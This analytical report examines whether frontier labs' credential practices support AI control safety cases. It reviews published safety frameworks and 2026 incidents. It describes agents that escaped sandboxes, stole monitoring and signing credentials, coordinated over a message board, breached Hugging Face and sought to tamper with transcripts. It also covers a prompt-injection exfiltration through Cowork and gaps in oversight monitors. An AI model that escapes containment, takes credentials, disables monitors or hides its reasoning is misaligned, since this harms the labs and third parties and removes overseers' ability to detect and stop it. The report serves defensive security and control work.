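Most of these documents now recognise that a lab's own agents could be dangerous. Few of them connect that danger to credentials.

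### Rules written to stop theft

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is about keeping people from stealing a model. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who attack when they see an opportunity.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies.
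- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

RAND treats the compromise of existing credentials as a separate category of attack. It also advises labs to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to let fewer people access the weights. But a lab could follow this advice and still leave the key to its monitoring system in a folder that agents can read, because that key doesn't give access to the weights.

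Limits on how fast data can leave a lab's network protect model weights better than they protect credentials. Carlucci and colleagues include these limits among the measures that labs have described in public. At a cap of 10 megabytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours to leave, which gives the lab time to notice, but a 40-character key would take only a few millionths of a second. An agent that uses the key inside the lab to switch off a monitor doesn't need to send any data out.

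Anthropic has published more specific rules on access, but they also focus on the weights. In October 2024, on a web page it still updates, Anthropic (2026) described the controls it planned for its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Access to the weights would be temporary, carry the fewest permissions possible, and require a hardware authentication device, a stated reason and an employee's approval.

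These rules limit lifetime and scope, and an agent would find it hard to satisfy them without human help. The same list includes role-based permissions for employees, central logs, and fake model weights as bait for intruders. It includes nothing about the keys that automated jobs use, such as where to store or when to replace them. Anthropic also called the descriptions non-binding.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone who wanted help with a weapon would more likely trick a public model than steal one, and that the danger from models that do AI research was sabotage from inside the company, which doesn't require theft. That is a fair argument about model theft. But many of the measures that restrain a skilled employee, such as narrow permissions and a second approver, would also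 restrain an AI agent, so the change removed one reason to build them.

People can misuse a model without stealing its weights. In 2026, unauthorised people used a contractor's valid credentials to access Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. A framework that protected only the weights would not cover this incident. A lab's rules for employees might not help either, because a contractor may work on machines that the lab doesn't manage.

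### Anthropic's revised policy

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 8, 2026 is much clearer about agents. The company plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". The company also warns that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that developers would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. This concern is close to the independence premise.

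Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if one careful lab stopped development while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. For AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that this will not happen. The argument would probably rest on some combination of internal compartments, restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about the models themselves. Anthropic itself plans to describe such systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to meet the industry recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

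Neither the plans nor the recommendations mention credentials. The omission is partly deliberate, because Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models and prefers to specify what a developer has to argue. This approach has some merit, since a rule that labs replace every key within 90 days would not have helped against agents as fast as those at Hugging Face. Requiring a lab to argue that its agents could not obtain the monitors' keys would make it think about the actual danger.

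In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises a good argument but "they decide what is a good argument". According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Outsiders can at least ask whether specific controls exist, even though those controls can become outdated.

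In its new policy, Anthropic commits to either follow the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy deviations. This could meaningfully constrain how it handles credentials. If a report stated that no agent could read the monitors' keys, Anthropic would have to keep that true or disclose that it no longer was. The disclosure might come late, since Anthropic usually reports deviations in the next Risk Report, and the reports come out every three to six months.

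Anthropic's separate *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives dates but few details. As of October 19, 2026, Anthropic aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. The public version omits the list, so readers can't tell whether it includes credentials. Anthropic also aimed to have its central records and the AI analysis of them in place by January 1, 2027.

The schedule may be too slow by Anthropic's own forecast. The company considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, perhaps months before the broad hardening is due. Work on isolated networks has gone faster than Anthropic expected. In May 2026 it doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

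### OpenAI's frameworks and its plan of action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to what a model can do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, a model with High cybersecurity capability triggers security controls. If OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, it probably also has to add safeguards against misalignment. But the framework did not yet specify what OpenAI would do about a model at the next level, Critical. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical.

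A lab that ties safeguards to capability also has to estimate capability correctly. OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Basic credential rules, such as not giving an agent an administrator's key it has no use for, don't depend on such an estimate.

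The *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses credential hygiene more directly. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it calls for multi-factor authentication and multi-party approval for sensitive actions, encryption of unreleased weights, and sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections. Multi-factor authentication suits employees better than automated jobs.

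After the July incident, OpenAI published a plan of action that covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The security part consists mainly of these measures:

- Outgoing connections from research clusters go only to a small set of approved destinations.
- High-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls.
- OpenAI's own models regularly test the boundaries for weaknesses.
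- New sensors and decoys help to detect intruders, and a common standard for monitoring covers changes to identities and permissions.

None of these measures sets a rule for storing, limiting or replacing secrets. This omission is notable because agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager on July 19. The plan does include controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries, which agents had done that day with stolen cloud credentials. But those controls don't address how the agents got the credentials.

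OpenAI had reason to start with networks. An agent can't use a stolen key if it has no network route to the system the key opens, and network rules can protect against keys the lab has forgotten about. These rules help less inside the lab, where some systems have to communicate.

The most direct statement about access came before the plan, in August, when OpenAI wrote that it had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges". A standing privilege is access that an identity holds even when it has no task that requires it. Reducing such access follows the principle of least privilege, but OpenAI doesn't say which identities lost access or how much they kept, so someone who checked a year later could not tell whether it had done what it said.

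Later documents continue the emphasis on containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes offline environments for training. Its red-team agents found escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, puts sandboxes first during research, followed by alignment tests and monitoring once staff use a model. An OpenAI post for software developers departs partly from this emphasis by including agent identity among the controls the company uses to run persistent agents. A separate identity for each agent would help attribute actions to specific agents.

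OpenAI has committed to specific response times. Its new monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If the same rule had applied to the alert on July 19, staff would have paused the activity more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. Waiting the full hour could still take too long in other cases. On July 11, agents shared the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers with one another within 26 minutes.

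OpenAI has disclosed more about what its models did with other people's credentials than about how it manages its own. In September it published a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with six incident reports. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* that the incident reports describe models using leaked keys, uploading data publicly and getting around network limits. Such reports help outsiders judge how models behave, but they cover only incidents the company has noticed.

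### Google DeepMind, Europe and California

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends security in line with RAND's levels, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities, so it shares RAND's focus on the theft of weights. This version also added the risk that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut it down, and it extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind's July 2026 control roadmap goes much further and treats the company's agents as potential adversaries, but it is a plan for developing safeguards and not part of the framework.

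The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering both agents and credentials. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for multi-factor authentication, restrictions on shared accounts, and regular checks of which people and software have access to unreleased weights. It also treats models as possible insider threats, since they might copy themselves outside the company or sabotage its work.

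The code largely treats identity rules and protections against models as insiders separately. Its identity rules mainly protect networks and weights, while its main technical measure against models as insiders is to run them in sandboxes. A lab could follow the identity rules and sandbox its models, yet still run its monitors on a credential that an agent could obtain. But a regulator would have a basis for asking about such a credential, and the AI Office can request information that the public never sees.

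SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights against outsiders and insiders. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, who may be the best source people outside the lab have on practices that are hard to observe, such as key sharing. Carlucci and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code defines loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight.

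California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. This makes published promises enforceable, but it may also discourage specific ones. A lab that promises no agent credential will last longer than an hour could be in violation because of a single forgotten key, so it may prefer to promise "appropriate access controls", which is almost impossible to violate. The law can make labs address a subject, but it lets them decide how much detail to give.

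OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists weak access controls among the cybersecurity problems that have lasted for decades. A rule on credentials would fit the proposed requirement well, particularly if it applied to automated jobs as well as employees.

### Responsibilities that outsiders cannot verify

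Even a detailed rule is hard to enforce if nobody knows who is responsible for it. Carlucci and colleagues studied this problem in a generic frontier lab that uses an AI coding agent internally. They reconstructed the lab from public documents, regulation and control research, and assumed that it already had sandboxes, monitoring, code review and restricted access. They then applied three methods from safety engineering:

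- System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treats the published frameworks as an early design for the lab. It checks whether each control has somebody in charge, a way to get feedback, and coordination with other controls.
- System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls what, then looks for ways in which a control action could cause harm, for example by coming too late.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ways in which ordinary variation in daily work could add up to a hazard, even if nothing clearly breaks.

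They preferred these to methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to failed components. A credential can cause harm without any component failing. For example, the login system accepts a valid key, the agent completes its task, and the monitor records what it is set to record.

The STECA analysis produced about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents were fairly detailed about enforcement, such as access controls, sandboxes and monitoring, but much less so about who sets the rules. For four tasks, they did not identify anyone responsible:

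- maintaining the policy on access
- assessing catastrophic risk and preparing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model
- reporting incidents.

The gap in access policy is the most relevant to credentials. Suppose a team adds one permission a week to the account its agents use, and a reviewer approves each change because it is small and justified. After a year the account has 52 more permissions, and nobody has considered whether an agent should have all of them. The study makes the same point about code review, which evaluates individual changes but not their combined effect. A lab needs someone who reviews the full set of permissions and can remove them as well as add them.

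The study found a similar imbalance in decisions about deployment. The documents named somebody who could expand a model's use, by allowing temporary deployment before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. This matters for the revocation premise because responders can lose hours if they don't know who is allowed to decide to withdraw access, even though withdrawing it may take only a few seconds.

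These findings cover published documents, not what happens inside any lab. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the missing owners may exist but be undisclosed, and that other analysts could reasonably draw the system differently. Outsiders can still use their method to compare each requirement with other evidence, such as research or whistleblower accounts, and mark it as supported, violated or unknown. They can then make a specific disclosure request for each unknown.

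### Secrecy and confidential checks

Labs have a good reason to keep some of this information private. Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections. A public list of which systems hold which keys would help an intruder choose what to attack first, and a list of systems that don't yet meet the lab's standards would help even more.

This argument is much weaker for general properties of the system. Without naming a product or a machine, a lab could state that its agents' credentials expire within an hour and that none of those credentials gives access to the monitoring system. This would give the public two facts that matter to a control safety case. An intruder would learn that a stolen token had to be used quickly, but not where to find one.

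Secrecy also offers less protection against a lab's own agents. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. An agent working under one of those employees' accounts might be able to read the reports too. Control researchers usually assume a hostile agent knows which measures are in use, so a control argument shouldn't depend on hiding them from it.

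Labs can also let outsiders inspect the details in confidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that labs commonly say in their policies that they intend to set up internal and external oversight, though the arrangements vary. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers see a Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company.

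Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important safety information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. A separate outside check, done about once a year, covers only procedures, so it could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time but not that the report's statements about security were true.

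OpenAI has begun letting assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They work in a secure environment at OpenAI's offices, which addresses much of the concern about leaks. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic has also committed to embedding evaluators, and planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support their access and independence.

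Security certifications are another form of confidential audit. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to several recognised standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, according to Blockport. Auditors for these standards look at how a company manages access. But the company helps to define which systems the audit covers, and an audit of its customer-facing services may reveal little about the research clusters where its agents run. The auditors also don't normally check whether an AI agent could obtain the credentials of its own monitor.

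In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still writing the framework. If the framework required a lab to state which credentials each training run could obtain, internal assessors would have a specific claim to check.

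An assessor would need to check a lab's credentials repeatedly, because somebody can save a new key on a machine the day after an audit. Each month, the assessor could place a test agent in an ordinary research job and list every system the agent can open with its own credentials or with others it finds. The list would stay inside the lab. The assessor would publish only whether it included the monitors, the logs or the shutdown tools, and how long the lab took to fix any problem.

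## Is credential hygiene necessary for AI control, and is it enough?

Suppose an assessor finds that an agent in an ordinary research job can open the store that holds the monitors' logs. The lab might reply that a monitor would catch the agent first, that an agent this capable would get in anyway, or that it could do little harm once inside. If any reply is right, the lab's control safety case could still hold.

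The argument against the lab has three steps:

1. A control safety case depends on five premises about infrastructure: containment, attribution, independence, revocation and fidelity.
2. Some common ways of handling credentials make one or more of these premises false.
3. Frontier labs have handled credentials in those ways.

If all three steps are right, a control safety case for such a lab fails until the lab changes its practices. The argument is mostly sound, but it supports a narrower requirement than good credential hygiene in general.

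### Does control need all five premises?

Control doesn't strictly need all five, because a lab can sometimes use a substitute. If an agent can reach systems the lab didn't grant it access to, the lab can give the red team the same access and repeat the test. If the lab can't tell its agents apart, it can commit to stopping all of them after any serious incident and accept the lost work. Revocation hardly matters for an agent that could do no serious damage however long it kept its access. If the test environment is unrealistic, the lab can run its tests in the real one.

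There is no obvious substitute for keeping the logs and the shutdown tool independent of the agents. The red team's results come from the logs, and stopping every agent requires a working shutdown tool. If an agent can obtain the credentials for either, the lab can't trust its evidence that the other arrangements are working.

The substitutes also require the lab to know what its agents can reach, since a red team can't test extra access that nobody has found. For control, the lab therefore needs an accurate, current record of the credentials its agents can obtain, and those must not include the credentials of its oversight tools. A lab could fail both requirements even if it replaces every key each month, while forgotten passwords that no agent can reach wouldn't prevent it from meeting them.

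### Bad practice at real labs

Whether a bad credential practice makes a premise of AI control false usually depends on where the credential is. A static key breaks containment only if an agent can get it. Sharing a credential is harder to excuse because it makes actions harder to attribute wherever agents use that credential. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's software registry.

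The best evidence that frontier labs have had poor credential hygiene comes from OpenAI, partly because it has published so much. In July 2026 its agents could read the credentials of its monitoring tool, and a stolen signing key still worked six days after the theft. At xAI, a leaked key still worked about two months after an employee received a warning.

There is less evidence about other labs. METR found vulnerabilities in some of Anthropic's internal systems, but Anthropic's own incidents began with an open network connection, not its keys. *Agentic containment escapes* (Kennedy, 2026) describes disclosures from Meta and Google in which models also received internet access by mistake. Those cases are evidence against the fidelity premise but reveal little about how the companies store credentials. The third step is therefore true of some labs at some times, but nobody has shown that it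 is true of the whole industry, or of OpenAI after its repairs.

A lab whose safety case fails in this way may never have an accident, particularly if its agents are well behaved. But it cannot justify claiming that it could stop a hostile agent.

### Can monitoring compensate?

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads models' chains of thought, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, it also found that a second model reviewing risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript it tested.

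If staff had been paged that early, and had followed OpenAI's new 30-minute rule and paused the activity, the intrusion would probably not have happened. Hugging Face's servers first disclosed secrets at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and more than a day before that, no agent had yet posted the 14 Hugging Face user tokens that the attack began with. The margin is smaller if OpenAI counts the breach from the first command on a Hugging Face machine, at 16:07, because the page might have come several hours after the tokens were posted on the message board.

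However, OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the activity looked like, and it gives no false alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff fifty times a day would also have caught the July activity, but staff might have been ignoring its alerts by then.

On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic check of which network services other machines offer, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the registry both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the registry the previous evening, and they kept those rights for another eight days.

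An internal team had seen an earlier sign around May 26, when an agent used the message board and got internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Yet in early July, after an outage had exposed the compromise of the registry, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

The slow step was deciding what to do, so better detection would not have fixed this. OpenAI has also changed that step, with a new rule that makes pausing the default, and it is building tools that automatically end an evaluation if staff don't respond quickly to a page. The rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27, since the responders had established that the alert was real. But OpenAI describes the rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and the June 27 alert came from a conventional security tool.

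Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, its defences blocked many intrusion attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up. Kaspersky and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) both report that its detection system later connected the signals but didn't raise the alert's priority or page anyone.

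The July agents were also unusually easy to monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. But the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Control research assumes a hostile model that can plan without leaving readable traces, and a chain-of-thought monitor might miss such a model entirely.

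Monitoring can reduce the harm from stray credentials. Anthropic reports that an automated check in Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. If that rate applied to a lab whose agents tried to use stray credentials 30 times a month, about five attempts would get past the check. Removing half of the stray credentials as well would reduce that to two or three.

But monitoring can make up for poor credential hygiene in most of a lab only if the hygiene around the monitor itself is good. A monitor may catch an agent using a stolen key to a dataset, but perhaps not if the agent has also stolen the key to the monitor and disabled it.

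### Do unknown software flaws make hygiene pointless?

OpenAI's first attempted repair seems to support this objection. On July 5 and 6, it removed the shared registry credential from new research jobs, blocked the part of the registry that contained the known flaw, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt registry failed on July 6, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

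Removing the credential closed the June route, which had required both the credential and a flaw. But the registry still had its own internet connection and other flaws that nobody had discovered. On July 9, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the registry. Credential hygiene alone could not have made the registry safe to share with these agents, and OpenAI eventually removed it from the environment.

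This is good evidence that credential hygiene is insufficient, but much weaker evidence that it is pointless, because narrow permissions did stop an agent elsewhere in the same incident. At Hugging Face, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got its code onto a production machine and obtained the machine's temporary credentials. These let it read information about the machine and the container it was in. When it tried to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets, the system blocked the requests. The agent had already got past the software defences, so the limit on its credentials kept it from going further.

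A machine's identity was too weak to read the secrets, but another agent used it to request tokens for a storage program, which had a stronger identity. According to trackr.live, these tokens were valid for 24 hours and carried the right to create containers throughout the cluster, and the agents used that right to take full control of a machine. A lab that calls a credential narrow has to check what other credentials its holder can request.

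A different kind of limit, on what an automated system would execute, worked better at the end of the attack. The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code that targeted the system that builds its software. trackr.live reports that an execution policy stopped malicious changes to the build scripts, although according to OpenAI the agents did get the system to send a network signal.

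A simple calculation shows how software flaws and stray credentials interact. Suppose an agent has to pass four barriers to reach a lab's model weights. In an untidy lab, stray credentials open three of them, so the agent needs to find only one software flaw. In a tidy lab, it needs a flaw at every barrier. If the chance of finding one at each barrier is p, and the barriers are independent, the agent's chance of success is:

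p in the untidy lab, and p⁴ in the tidy lab

| Chance of finding a flaw at each barrier (illustrative) | Untidy lab | Tidy lab |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% |

Credential hygiene helps enormously against an agent that finds a flaw one time in five, but hardly at all against one that nearly always finds a flaw. The actual advantage is probably smaller than the table shows, because barriers that run the same software can share a flaw. The objection is therefore wrong about agents that still fail at many barriers, though it may become correct as agents improve.

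### Could a safety case assume that credentials will leak?

A lab could instead assume that its agent will steal every credential it can find, and argue that the damage would still be tolerable. Security engineers often design systems this way. Horatau points out that developers of modern browsers assume an attacker will eventually get out of the sandbox, so they add further barriers to limit the harm. OpenAI now designs its research environment on a similar assumption, that any single job, service or machine may be compromised. It says that even the compromise of an entire cluster should leave few or no paths outward.

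A safety case of this kind would have to show at least four things:

- The lab knows every credential the agent could steal and everything it could open with them, including any power to issue new credentials.
- The worst damage in those systems is tolerable, even if all copies of the model act together.
- Whatever limits the damage, such as network rules, backups or shutdown tools, does not depend on a credential the agent could steal.
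- The agent could not do serious harm with the access that the lab gave it on purpose.

Even perfect credential hygiene would not stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Redwood Research argues that agents doing AI research could cause a catastrophe without breaking any permission rule. For example, an agent with legitimate access to a powerful model's weights might start copies of the model that nobody oversees, or an agent whose job is to produce training data might poison the data for future models.

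The lab also has to consider credentials that come from outside. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder could carry both hidden instructions and an attacker's own API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic was an approved destination. The user's own credentials were safe, so an accurate list of the credentials Claude could steal would have missed the danger. Anthropic fixed the problem by rejecting requests that don't carry the session's own token.

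If a lab can meet these conditions, it has a better reply than pointing to monitoring or saying that stopping software flaws is hopeless. It would still need good credential hygiene, but in fewer places. Suppose a lab has 200 credentials, of which 12 could lead to serious damage. It has to protect the 12 extremely well and can tolerate mistakes with the other 188, provided none of them can be used to reach any of the 12. That seems more realistic than expecting a large research organisation to make no mistakes with any of the 200.

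### What the repairs restore

The fixes companies have made since 2025 mostly help with containment and revocation. The table also includes separate credentials for each cluster, the obvious remedy for the shared connector that gave agents administrator rights at Hugging Face.

| Repair | Premises it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping credentials out of the sandbox (Anthropic) | Containment | Misuse of granted access; credentials from outside |
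| Blocking containers from the metadata service (noze) | Containment, revocation | Other credentials stored in the container |
| A separate credential for each cluster | Containment, attribution | Theft of the whole set from one place |
| Replacing secrets widely (Hugging Face) | Revocation | Services that still accept an old key |
| Paging a responder within minutes (Hugging Face) | Revocation | A wrong decision after the page |
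| Removing the shared registry (OpenAI) | Containment | Other shared services |

Anthropic's rule is the most dependable of these because a key that was never in the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a careless user, a resourceful model or an outside attacker. Hugging Face's block on the metadata service extends the same idea to credentials that a program could request. trackr.live reports that the block now covers all the company's workloads.

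Separate credentials for each cluster would have slowed the July agents considerably. The shared connector gave them administrator rights over two clusters within one second, according to trackr.live. But they also found 136 keys in a single stored object. If a company kept all its cluster credentials together like that, separating them would help little. Kaspersky advises against storing secrets in large batches.

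Hugging Face was right to replace more secrets than it knew the agents had taken, since nobody could be sure what they had copied. But replacing a signing key doesn't immediately disable the old one. As trackr.live explains, services that check tokens often keep a local copy of the keys they accept, and some update it only every few hours. Until a service updates its copy, a thief with the old key can still make tokens it accepts. A lab estimating how fast it can withdraw access should therefore use the slowest of these update times.

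None of the repairs in the table directly restores independence. OpenAI expects models to attack the control environment itself, and its report calls for several independent controls for each security objective, but its plan doesn't mention separate credentials for its monitors. Replacing the monitoring tool's stolen credentials would help only until agents got into the same secrets manager again.

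Each repair also changes the environment, so earlier control tests may no longer represent it accurately. If the repair makes the environment safer, the old results will usually be too pessimistic, which is a tolerable error. But they could be too optimistic if the repair also makes the agent harder to monitor.

### What the repairs cost

The virtual machine that contained Anthropic's desktop agent also kept out customers' security software, so administrators could not inspect what happened inside. Anthropic lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring. The first version also ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program outside, so that only the code the agent executes stays in the virtual machine.

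OpenAI's researchers lost more access. After the incident, OpenAI at first denied research jobs all outgoing network access and cut them off from the registry. High-risk jobs can now reach the web only through a cache, for specific workflows. Other research jobs can fetch live pages through the cache, but only with case-by-case approval. On July 25, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and the models derived from it.

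Restricting agents' access can also lead to more attempts to break out. On May 8, an agent received a task that referred to documents on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. After reasoning about this at length, it tried to compromise the registry. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings especially often when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Researchers who restrict access in an environment therefore have to check that its tasks are still possible, which is tedious across a large training run.

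Blocking the metadata service has a smaller drawback. Some storage software needs it for particular features, and trackr.live advises engineers to try any restriction on a development cluster first.

Better containment sometimes saves people time. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%. Users had been approving about 93% of such requests, so the requests probably provided little protection. A lab might likewise give its agents more freedom within a boundary it trusts.

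The burden could grow if agents take over more of the research. Redwood Research considers a scenario with 200,000 agents that think 30 times faster than people. Each agent would lose the equivalent of 30 hours of human work while waiting an hour for approval. Redwood also notes that when several users share a resource, a designer has to waste some of its capacity or let the users learn something about one another's activity. A lab racing its competitors will be tempted to use the full capacity and accept the leak, and the agents on OpenAI's registry showed what can result.

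### An ordinary failure or a warning?

Horatau calls the July incident a "major security operational failure". OpenAI put agents trained to exploit software into an environment not built for hostile code. Engineers have dealt with this kind of problem for more than 30 years. Kaspersky agrees that the techniques used at Hugging Face were not new, and trackr.live thinks a person with the shared connector's credential could have got just as far within hours.

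The events of July 19 also fit this reading. One group of agents escaped a container through a publicly known Linux flaw. Another used a signing key that earlier agents had left where anyone could read it. Routine patching and a more thorough clean-up would probably have stopped both.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, draws a different lesson in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they have the same motivations. Cotra wants a new science and minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat, and wants the rules to apply to every lab.

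The agents' behaviour supports this. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Better key storage would have limited the credentials they could use without making them less willing to take part. Even Kaspersky, which emphasises ordinary mistakes, says that an agent can try 500 approaches where a human attacker might try five. Weaknesses that a security team had reasonably put off fixing can then become urgent.

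Kennedy holds both views, and that seems right. The summer's incidents were failures in how people set up exercises, and OpenAI's agents also showed that capable models will examine their containment and exploit its weaknesses. The two views mostly answer different questions. Horatau explains how OpenAI could have prevented or limited the damage in July, while Cotra asks what will contain the next models.

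The ordinary reading is the better guide to what labs should fix first. Many of the repairs are well understood, and a lab that hasn't made them can't learn much from a control test because it doesn't know what its agents can reach. But even a competent security team might not have solved the problem for good. OpenAI closed a known route in early July, and the agents found another within about a day of the evaluations restarting.

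Cotra warns against relying on security alone, which gives labs no reason to neglect credentials in the meantime. In the four-barrier example, if an agent has a 50% chance of finding a flaw at each barrier, removing stray credentials reduces its chance of success from 50% to 6%. If it has a 99% chance at each barrier, its chance of success falls only from 99% to 96%. A lab whose agents were close to that level would need strong evidence that they would not attack, or it would have to keep them away from anything that could cause a catastrophe.
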